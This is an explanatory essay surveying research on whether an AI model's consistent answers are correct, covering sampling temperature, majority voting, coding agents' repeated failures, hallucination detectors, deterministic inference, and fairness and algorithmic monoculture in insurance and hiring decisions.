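Llama's answers were more likely to be right when they were consistent, especially at the higher temperature, because more random sampling makes consistency a stricter test. Suppose the model gives option B a probability of 70% and option C 30%, and passes the test if it chooses B at least nine times out of ten. At a temperature of 1, it will pass only about 15% of the time. At 0.3, B's probability rises to about 94%, and the model passes about 90% of the time. A low temperature therefore hides the model's uncertainty, while the answers that pass at a high temperature are mostly those it strongly favours.

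Agreement can be nearly useless for identifying correct answers. Mixtral, a larger model, answered almost every question consistently, so its consistent answers were barely more accurate than its answers overall. It gave a wrong answer almost every time on about 29% of all the questions.

Mistral's results on the medical exam were worse still. At a temperature of 1, its consistent answers were right only 19% of the time, about the same as random guessing among five options and well below its average. It may have favoured certain answer letters or been misled by details in the questions, but the scores alone can't show why. Across the models tested on the medical exam at a temperature of 0.3, the accuracy of consistent answers closely followed overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91, so the reliability of a consistent answer depended largely on the model's knowledge of the subject.

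### Altered pictures of familiar things

Even a model that knows a subject well can be consistently wrong about it. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures, and about three quarters of their answers were the correct count for the unaltered version.

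Vo and colleagues then asked two of the models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, each question five times. On average, 93% of a model's answers to a question matched its most common answer, but only 18% of the answers were right. The models' average stated confidence was 91%. At least one of the five answers was right on only 27% of the questions, so on most questions a user could have asked five times without getting a correct answer.

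Vo and colleagues examined a small open model whose vision component turns a picture into numbers for its language component. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time, but the full model's answer was "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The language component's knowledge of animals seems to have overridden what was in the picture.

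The researchers chose pictures for which the familiar answer was wrong, so 18% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary photographs, where that answer is usually right. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5 scored 31%. But the test shows a serious weakness in using agreement as evidence. The habit that makes a model answer "two legs" for every normal chicken also makes it do so for the altered one, so its answers are about as consistent when they are wrong as when they are right.

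### Coding agents that fail five times out of five

Programmers can check a bug fix by running tests, which makes consistent failures easy to count. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each model tried each task five times and could submit a patch (a proposed change to the code) each time. The last column of the table shows how similar a model's wrong patches for the same task were, from 0 (no overlap in the text) to 1 (identical).

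| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five patches, all wrong | Share of failed runs from those tasks | Similarity of the wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% | 0.26 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so anyone who monitored only whether it finished would have seen no failures. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches were wrong. Bad luck can't explain this, because if GPT-5 had had the same 44% chance of success on every task, it would have failed all five times on only two or three of them. Gemini's failures were easier to see, since it submitted nothing in 30% of its runs, sometimes because it kept rereading the same files until it ran out of steps.

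In one task, the Astropy astronomy library was silently converting a certain kind of data, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning, and all five of its runs failed. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed five times. Asking agents to explain the bug before editing the code barely changed their success rates, which went from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude.

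Mehta argues that the agents usually repeat one misreading, because wrong patches for the same task are far more alike than patches for different tasks, which score about 0.01. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two attempts to repair the same bug will probably touch the same files and use the same names. A better comparison is with all the patches each model submitted for the same task, right or wrong. Their average similarity was 0.13 for Claude, 0.29 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Llama and 0.42 for Gemini, so the wrong patches were about as alike as the models' patches in general. (Mehta calls Claude's patches the most consistent, but by these figures Gemini's were the most alike and Claude's the least.) The Astropy case shows that repeated misreadings happen, but some of the other tasks may have been too hard, and the agent may have failed in a different way each time.

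Trying another model doesn't always help either. On eight of the 50 tasks, none of the four models fixed the bug in any run. On seven, at least three of the models submitted five patches that all failed.

### Models that agree with their own earlier output

Many automated systems have a model check its own work, which only makes sense if the model applies the same standards when it produces work and when it checks it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models do this, using ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. In one of their twelve tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, it lists true attributes of an example and later judges its own list. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently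 observed and strategically important, then rejected its own description. Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the scores for chance agreement, as kappa does for pairs of physicians.

They then compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). Proniakin and colleagues had models play doctor and patient, collected the doctor model's mistakes and turned each into a short scenario that might provoke the same mistake in another model. Medical experts confirmed 211 different mistakes. In one, the model treated new chest tightness in a patient with heart disease mainly as anxiety and gave no urgent safety advice.

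Models that agreed more with themselves made more of these mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig accounted for each model's performance on a medical exam. By their estimate, if one model makes 60% of the mistakes, another whose agreement score is 0.2 higher would make about 65%. They call this a "consistency dilemma" because the same agreement makes a model convenient for automated work.

The statistical evidence for this is thin. The analysis has 440 data points, each pairing a model with one of 49 medical concepts, but it appears to cover only nine models, because the researchers had to drop Gemini 3 Pro. When they compared concepts within the same model, they found no significant link (p = 0.66). A model that gave more consistent answers about seizures than about asthma was no more likely to make mistakes about seizures. The finding therefore rests on differences between about nine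 models, four of them from OpenAI, and the large number of concepts does little to make up for having so few models.

A correlation across so few models is weak evidence. If two traits measured in ten unrelated models have a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be close to zero or very high. Models also differ in age, size and training, and any of these could affect both how often a model agrees with itself and how often it makes medical mistakes. Ten models are too few to reliably separate so many possible causes.

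The result also depends heavily on one of the twelve tests. In that test, the model has to give a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation and then say whether the explanation is incomplete. A "yes" counts as consistent. Without this test, the estimated effect falls by 45% and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). The test may partly measure something other than consistency. A capable model might write a fairly complete explanation even when told not to, correctly say that it is complete, and lose a point for inconsistency, which would make better models look less consistent.

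Another problem is that the choice of mistakes puts GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage, because Proniakin and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of them made the mistake when first tested. GPT-5 still avoided 44% of the mistakes in the final test, second only to GPT-5.2's 53%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided 20%.

The study is therefore weak evidence that consistency makes models more dangerous, and somewhat better evidence against assuming that it makes them safer, because nothing in the data supports that assumption.

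### Comparing models, comparing tasks and repeating one task

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Some compare models to see whether the more consistent ones are more accurate, while others compare tasks to see whether a given model is more accurate on those it handles consistently. A user who repeats a single question has a different problem, which is to judge whether the recurring answer is right.

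A model that answers more consistently than another is not reliably more accurate. On HotpotQA, the two most consistent models were also the two most accurate, but in the medical study, models that agreed with themselves more often made more mistakes. In the coding study, the result depends on the measure of consistency. Claude fixed the most bugs, and of all the models it varied least in the number of steps it took but most in the patches it wrote. Comparing accuracy directly is therefore a more reliable way to choose between two models.

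Language models are often more accurate on the tasks they answer consistently. This was true of the HotpotQA agents and of the small models on the general exam. Much of the link comes from difficulty, since easier questions tend to get answers that are both consistent and correct. Consistency can still help someone choose which answers to check by hand, because consistent answers need less checking. But making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate, because the questions stay just as hard. Consistency is also a less useful guide when the user already knows that a question is hard.

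Within a single task, running a model repeatedly and taking its most common answer helps only if that answer is right. Llama's most common answer over ten runs was right on 78.0% of the HotpotQA questions, 4.4 points more than a single answer. Gemini's accuracy fell slightly, from 72.2% to 71.7%. When a model has misread the question, as with the altered pictures, more runs mostly repeat the same mistake.

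### When agreement is evidence

How much a user should learn from agreement depends on how often the model is steady when it is right and how often it is steady when it is wrong:

odds of being right, given steady behaviour = odds of being right before × (share of right answers that are steady / share of wrong answers that are steady)

If a model is steady just as often on questions it gets wrong as on questions it gets right, its steadiness is no evidence that it is right. A rough calculation from Mehta's HotpotQA results counts a model as steady if it took at most two routes and as right if its most common answer was correct. Gemini was steady on 73% of the questions it got right and 32% of those it got wrong, a ratio of about 2.3. Knowing that Gemini was steady therefore raises the chance that it was right from 72% to 85%. Claude was steady on 81% of the questions it got right and 61%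 of those it got wrong, a ratio of only about 1.3, so the chance rises from 84% to 87%.

Claude was the more accurate model, but its consistency was weaker evidence that an answer was right, because it repeated more of its mistakes from run to run. This may become more common as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues report in *Too Consistent to Detect* that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between runs, but that self-consistent errors, the wrong answers a model gives repeatedly, do not decline in the same way. A better model would then make fewer mistakes, but comparing its answers across runs would reveal a smaller share of them.

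Agreement is usable evidence of correctness when someone has measured how often the model's consistent and inconsistent answers are right, on similar cases with known answers, and found a clear difference. An insurer could take 200 past claims with known correct outcomes, run each one ten times, and count how often the model's unanimous decisions were wrong. The temperature should be high enough that answers vary when the model is uncertain. The sample should also include unusual claims that look routine, since these are most likely to produce the same wrong decision ten times. Because the rates differ so much between models and subjects, the insurer would have to repeat the test when it changes the model or starts handling a new kind of claim.

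## How determinism can make an error permanent

A company whose model approves a claim on Monday and denies the same claim on Tuesday can make the model deterministic by setting the temperature to 0 and using code that rounds the same way every time. Identical claims then get identical decisions. But neither change teaches the model anything about claims, so some of its occasional mistakes will now happen every time the same claim comes up.

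### Averages and likeliest answers

Averaging is a safe way to remove variation from numerical estimates. Suppose the right figure for a car repair is $1,000, and a company's model answers $1,000 half the time and $1,400 the other half. Its mean squared error is (0² + 400²) / 2, or 80,000. If the company always gives the average answer, $1,200, the error is 200², or 40,000. Mean squared error is bias² + noise², and averaging removes the noise without changing the bias, so the expected squared error never rises, whatever the true figure is. In practice the company has to estimate the average from a few runs. With k independent runs, the expected squared error is bias² + noise²/k, which is 48,000 for five runs.

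The guarantee comes from averaging, not determinism. If the company fixes the seed instead, it keeps whichever of the two quotes that seed produces. That quote still has a 50% chance of being the wrong one, so the expected squared error is still 80,000.

"Approve" and "deny" can't be averaged, so the nearest equivalent is to always give the model's likeliest answer. If the model is right on a case with probability p, this makes it right every time when p is above one half and wrong every time when it is below. The table shows the results for two mixes of 100 cases.

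| Cases | Chance of a right answer in one run | Right answers expected if they vary | Right answers if the model always gives the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mix: 60 cases | 60% | 36 | 60 |
| First mix: 40 cases | 30% | 12 | 0 |
| First mix: total | | 48 | 60 |
| Second mix: 60 cases | 40% | 24 | 0 |
| Second mix: 40 cases | 90% | 36 | 40 |
| Second mix: total | | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 48% to 60% in the first mix and falls from 60% to 40% in the second. The second started out better, so the company can't predict from overall accuracy whether accuracy will rise or fall. It would have to know how often the model is right on each kind of case.

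Some people are worse off even when the total number of right decisions rises. In the first mix, 40 claimants each had a 30% chance of a right decision. Under the deterministic system they have no chance, and applying again won't help.

A temperature of 0 doesn't always produce the most likely answer, because the software picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely conclusion. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before deciding an insurance claim. In 40% of runs, it starts with the policy's exclusions and denies the claim. In the other 60%, it starts with either the date of the accident (30%) or the amount (30%) and approves the claim. Approval is more likely overall, but at a temperature of 0 the model always starts with the exclusions and denies the claim.

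### Majority voting

Many developers run a model several times and keep the most common answer. With enough runs, this has the same effect as always giving the model's most likely answer, even though the method relies on answers that vary. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer as the number of runs grows. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right one shrinks to zero.

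This is what voting does to the two mixes:

| Runs per case | Accuracy, first mix | Accuracy, second mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 60% |
| 9 | 48% | 56% |
| 101 | 59% | 41% |
| No limit | 60% | 40% |

Nine runs leave total accuracy on the first mix unchanged, because the gains on the 60 easier cases and the losses on the 40 harder ones cancel out. In tests on real questions, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) also found that extra runs helped on easy questions and hurt on difficult ones, so total accuracy did not always rise with the number of runs.

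*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on 198 science problems from 34.2% to 36.9% and a small Llama model's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the individual problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose because a few large gains, of up to 70 percentage points, outweighed many losses. Stronger models presumably have fewer problems on which a wrong answer is the most common one, so voting should lower their accuracy on fewer problems.

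A majority vote also discards some right answers that the model produced. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, but the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. So when the majority was wrong, a better way of choosing could have picked the right answer 43% of the time. A method that overrules the majority will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, though.

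### Disagreement as a warning

Determinism also hides doubt. Suppose that, with random sampling, a model approves one claim 55% of the time and another 99% of the time. If an adjuster runs each claim ten times, the first will almost certainly get mixed decisions and the second probably won't, so the adjuster knows which claim to review. At a temperature of 0, the model approves both claims all ten times.

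Researchers have built error detectors on this idea. The best known uses semantic entropy, a method that Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The software samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, judged by whether each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups. A high value suggests that the model is making something up.

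Grouping replies by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose ten replies about when a policy expires are all worded differently, but seven mean 31 March and three mean 30 April. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, the same as if all ten replies gave different dates. Counting meanings gives 0.88 bits, which reflects real but limited uncertainty.

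The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar said so in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) and added that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic".

### Errors that do not vary

Tan and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each question, they took a model's answer at a temperature of 0 and sampled 15 more at 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

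Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

Larger models may also make more self-consistent errors partly because of how these errors are defined. Suppose a model favours one wrong answer over the right one by 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1. All 15 samples would then agree about 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1 and all 15 agree about 83% of the time. In the same way, a larger model that only became surer of its mistakes would turn inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones without making any new mistakes. This would be just as bad for anyone who relies on disagreement as a warning.

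Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector. The first uses the average probability of the tokens in the answer, the second prompts the model to say whether its answer is true, and the third uses semantic entropy. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the numbers inside the model as it processes them. The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows each detector's average score across four models and both sets of questions.

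| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, tested on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |

On errors where all the samples agree, semantic entropy drops from the best of the three methods that need no training to slightly worse than a coin flip. This is almost true by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the errors for that agreement. Some right answers vary a little, so the detector rates them as more suspicious than the errors. The other detectors also got worse, which is more informative because they don't compare samples. Even the numbers inside the model separate its repeated mistakes from its right answers less clearly.

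### Checking with a second model

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to bring in a different model. Of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led a large Llama model to make the same error consistently. So they have a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and they train another probe on the second model's internal numbers. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

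score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

λ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen by testing which value works best on separate questions. The second model only has to read the answer once, which takes much less computation than generating 10 or 20 new answers. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the test questions came from the other set.

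Much of the gain seems to come from having a stronger model read the answer. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original probe scored 0.825 on science questions. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.874 alone, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. A small Llama model also helped, even though its probe scored only 0.813 alone. Combining it with the original probe gave 0.845, so the two models must have missed somewhat different errors. The method needs training questions with known answers, and access to the models' internal numbers, which customers of commercial services usually don't have.

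Another model's opinion is also less useful if the two models share a misconception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The 87% doesn't contradict the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, who took all the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error and counted how often the second model consistently made the same one. The legal study's figure covers only models that had already answered wrongly.

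Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. If γ is the correlation between the votes, then according to *Odds Law* (2026) a committee of n voters is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen models are worth about four, and no number of models is worth more than five. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models, likewise concludes that shared errors leave some mistakes that a larger committee can't remove.

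### The argument against deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and argues that "deterministic inference kills". It describes a language model as a probability distribution over answers, and argues that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. It argues for stable probabilities and meanings rather than identical text.

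Some of the researchers' evidence supports a different conclusion. In one experiment, they reworded questions and measured how much of its accuracy each of 17 models kept. At a temperature of 0, Claude kept 79% to 82%, depending on the task. With what they call stochastic decoding, it kept 85% to 91%, but that method takes the majority vote of ten samples, which itself removes variation. The comparison suggests that voting beats a single run at a temperature of 0, at least on these tasks and for most of the models. It doesn't show that users are better off with answers that vary.

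The reasoning tests use pass@16, which counts a model as successful if any of 16 attempts is right. This is a poor measure of what a user would get. A model that is right one time in ten would score about 81% if its attempts were independent, and somebody would still have to pick the right answer out of the 16.

The numbers themselves are also open to doubt. The caption of the reasoning results table calls them "simulated values", the caption of the main safety table refers to "our simulations", and a figure on accuracy and sample size is labelled "Placeholder". According to the text, one version of Llama 3 8B may gain about 20 points from voting on a sentiment task, but a later figure shows a gain of about 6. It would be unwise to treat these results as measurements until Joshi and colleagues publish the runs behind them.

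Joshi and colleagues' point about safety testing rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 1% of the time. A test at a temperature of 0 will probably see a harmless reply and pass it, but a user who presses "regenerate" until there are 16 replies has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful one. Anyone who offers a model with random sampling should therefore test it with random sampling. A company that both tests and runs the model at a temperature of 0 avoids this mismatch for that exact prompt. However, once an attacker finds a prompt that produces a harmful reply at that setting, it works every time, as Joshi and colleagues also mention.

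### What repeatable errors are good for

An error that happens every time is much easier for an engineer to deal with. Suppose a model wrongly denies a certain valid claim in 3% of runs. An engineer investigating the complaint needs 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. After changing the prompt, the engineer needs about 99 more clean runs to be similarly confident that the change helped. If the model makes the mistake every time, one run reproduces it and one more shows whether it is fixed. If it is, the correction holds whenever that claim comes up.

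Repeatability also helps a company see what else a correction has changed. Suppose two runs of the same model agree on 90% of cases. If the company compares decisions on 1,000 cases before and after the correction, about 100 will differ even if the correction did nothing. With a deterministic model, every difference comes from the correction.

Auditors also need repeatability. If a claimant appeals, the insurer should be able to run the decision again and examine how the model reached it, which is impossible if the second run takes a different path. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is essential for audits, for investigating past behaviour and for testing whether a software update has broken anything.

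This is a strong case, but it applies only after somebody has noticed the error. A model that wrongly denies every claim of some unusual kind may never produce an approval that would lead an adjuster to question the denials. Similarly, uniform advice to avoid peanuts left fewer children who ate them and whose health could show that the advice was wrong. How long a deterministic error lasts depends on how good the company is at finding mistakes by other means.

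But a system can be repeatable without giving everyone the most likely answer. LMSYS built a version of its software that lets a developer set a separate seed for each request. The software uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for every possible token, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total. Answers vary from one seed to another, but the same prompt and seed always give the same answer, even at a temperature above 0. A company can therefore sample at random, record the seed, and replay any decision later on the same system. This mode ran about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

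### Fixed answers and settled judgments

A fixed seed and a settled judgment can look the same from outside. Suppose a model would approve a claim in 70% of runs. With a fixed seed, it gives the same answer every time, but about 30% of seeds would still lead it not to approve the claim. The judgment becomes settled if something changes those odds. For example, if supplying a missing document raises the chance of approval to 98%, nearly every seed gives the same answer.

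Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model completing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. At a temperature of 0 it writes "eggs" every time, and nothing in the text shows that butter was almost as likely. A difference in rounding on another machine could reverse the order.

A small change in the prompt could do the same. If a new wording lowers the chance of approving a refund from 51% to 49%, the approval rate falls by only two percentage points with random sampling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, it falls from 100% to zero. The rewording experiment gives some idea of how often this happens. If Claude kept only about 80% of its accuracy at a temperature of 0, at least a fifth of its right answers must have become wrong on average, even though the rewording was not supposed to change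 the right answer.

Changing the seed and the wording is therefore a better test of whether a judgment is settled than repeating the same prompt.

An insurer can have both repeatable decisions and a warning when the system is unsure. It could run each claim nine times, with different seeds and a few different wordings, and record every run so that anyone can replay it later. If the nine runs agree, the insurer issues the decision, and if they split, a person looks at the claim. The insurer would pay for nine runs instead of one, and it would still need people to check a random sample of the unanimous decisions, because the nine runs would also agree if the system made the same error every time.

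## Whether fairness requires the same decision in like cases

Suppose two neighbours file identical, valid claims for storm damage, and their insurer's model happens to pay one and refuse the other. The refused neighbour can complain that the decision was wrong. Many people would say that the neighbour has a second complaint, which is that the insurer paid someone else with exactly the same claim. If they are right, consistency matters for fairness even apart from accuracy. The argument goes roughly like this:

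1. People who are alike in every relevant respect have equal claims.
2. If chance decides between them, nothing about either person justifies the difference.
3. Treating people with equal claims differently, without a justification, wrongs the one who does worse.

The principle that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle. Philosophers often call it formal justice because it applies whatever the content of the decisions.

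### Who decides which cases are alike

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that people are alike or unalike only with respect to some purpose. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) illustrates this with a tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets. They are alike to an employer who needs widget makers, but not to the coach of a men's basketball team. The principle that like cases should be treated alike therefore gives no guidance until someone has chosen the purpose, and people can disagree about that choice.

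Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules, such as "drive no faster than 50", and standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Two police officers will usually agree on who broke the rule, but the rule sets the same limit in thick fog as on a clear day. The standard lets the officers take the fog into account, but they may disagree about what speed is reasonable. Rules make decisions more consistent partly by ignoring differences that some people consider relevant.

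It is hard to say whether a language model that applies the law more steadily than human judges is a better judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reports that the human judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, and that this might show either their fallibility or their superior wisdom.

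A later experiment used technical questions of jurisdiction. Judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule than when it was a standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT consistently followed both the rule and the standard, and made none of the judges' errors.

On technical questions with a settled answer, judges do better when they apply the rules more consistently. It is less clear that this holds for the war crimes appeal. If a defendant's circumstances should count, a model that ignores them treats unlike cases alike. The sample was also small, with only about eight judges for each version of the case. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that AI should support human judges rather than fully replicate what they do.

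### Steady answers that depend on stereotypes

A model can answer a question the same way every time and still treat like cases differently. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions about people of different races, genders and social classes, such as which of two people stole some merchandise. They asked 448 of the questions 20 times each. Gemma 3 was the most consistent model, repeating its most common answer 99.7% of the time, but only 87.8% of its answers were right.

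The table compares this steadiness with the models' accuracy on all the questions about race and class that gave enough information to answer.

| Model | Runs that gave the most common answer | Accuracy when the right answer fits a stereotype | Accuracy when it goes against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 99.7% | 76% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.8% | 79% | 67% |
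| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5% | 76% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 79% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 73.4% | 72% | 61% |

All six models did worse overall when the facts went against a stereotype, and the steadiest model had the largest gap. Llama 3 was much less steady but had a similar gap to most of the others, so being less steady didn't make it fairer. But on the questions about race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate when the correct answer went against a stereotype, so the models do not simply favour stereotypes. Still, a model's accuracy should not depend on whether the correct answer fits a stereotype.

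### Whether two wrong decisions are fairer than one

The insurer could make its decisions consistent by refusing both neighbours. That would leave the first neighbour worse off and do nothing for the second. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Creel and Hellman point out that if a tool wrongly rejects one applicant, treating like cases alike means it should wrongly reject the next one too.

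A defender of the principle can reply that equal treatment is only one of the things that matter, so refusing both neighbours might be fairer in one respect but worse overall. This position is coherent, but it makes consistency a poor reason to get a second case wrong. The obvious remedy is to pay the neighbour whom the insurer refused.

Creel and Hellman go further and argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary when an employer or lender chooses people by a method that serves its own aims badly. A bank that turns away good borrowers loses money, but it has no duty to those borrowers to run its business well. They make exceptions for discrimination, for broken promises about how the choice will be made, and for settings such as criminal courts, where people are owed accuracy. The insurer has promised to pay valid claims, so it wrongs the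 neighbour it refuses, however it treats the other one.

Treating people differently by chance isn't always unfair either. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, tossing a coin gives each the same chance, and it is hard to think of a fairer method. The insurer doesn't need to leave the decision to chance, because it can pay both neighbours. The argument for treating like cases alike is therefore weaker than it first seems. A fair lottery can answer the second neighbour's complaint if there isn't enough for everyone, and otherwise the complaint is mostly about accuracy.

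### The same mistake by ten employers

Creel and Hellman are more worried about arbitrary decisions that many organisations repeat. A hiring program can learn accidental patterns from its training data. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in the data happened to be terrible employees, and the program therefore rejects everyone who went there. Those graduates can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the program, but they may not find work anywhere if most employers use it. Creel and Hellman call a system with this much reach an "algorithmic leviathan".

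One argument is that shutting someone out of a large part of an important area of life needs a justification, even if the program works well, and that an arbitrary program provides none. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the repeated rejection of the same people outcome homogenisation, and notes that it can also happen without algorithms, when hiring managers share the same prejudices.

Suppose 1,000 qualified candidates each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20% of them.

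| | Ten employers deciding independently | Ten employers using one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Candidates rejected at least once | 893 | 200 |
| Candidates rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 200 |

The chance that ten independent employers all reject the same qualified candidate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, it is 20%. Each employer is right equally often in both cases, so checking only their accuracy would not reveal the difference. The two systems would be equally bad if every rejection did equal harm, but one rejection alongside nine offers does a candidate very little harm, while ten rejections can mean unemployment. When harm builds up in this way, errors are worse if they fall on the same people.

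This kind of sharing is common. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies were using algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

### Whether a shared model leaves more people without work

The table counts offers, but a candidate can usually take only one job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people are left without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. If there are 800 jobs for the 1,000 candidates, 200 people get no job either way. Someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available. Using different algorithms can also exclude people whom every firm likes. If two firms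 both rank Ben second but have different favourites, each hires its favourite and Ben gets no job.

This reply is strong when the number of places is fixed. It is weaker for loans or welfare benefits, where an organisation may accept everyone above some threshold. If every lender wrongly puts the same person below the threshold, none of them has to reconsider in order to fill a place.

A shared tool can also make firms hire worse people, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own tool, as Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Suppose two firms hire one person each, one after the other, from three candidates. Ana is the best, Ben is second and Cal is the worst. A tool's most likely ranking is the correct one, and a ranking's probability halves with each pair it puts in the wrong order.

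If the first firm's tool mistakenly ranks Ben first, the same tool will rank Ana above Cal only 67% of the time. A separate tool will do so 76% of the time, because it doesn't share whatever error made the first one underrate Ana. Overall, Ana ends up without a job 14% of the time if the firms share a tool and 12% if they don't. With a slightly better shared tool, in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking 46% as likely instead of 50%, she still ends up without a job 13% of the time. But if the three candidates are evenly spaced in quality, each firm does better by choosing this better tool, whatever the other firm does.

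The loss in this example is small. Hedden and Raghavan add that firms could avoid it by combining many algorithms into one, though they doubt whether this is practical.

### Rejections by a real hiring vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed the hiring company pymetrics' decisions on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and an algorithm for each position uses their play to decide whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every application had independently had the average 42% chance of being rejected, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. In their own comparison, the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found that more people were rejected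 for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

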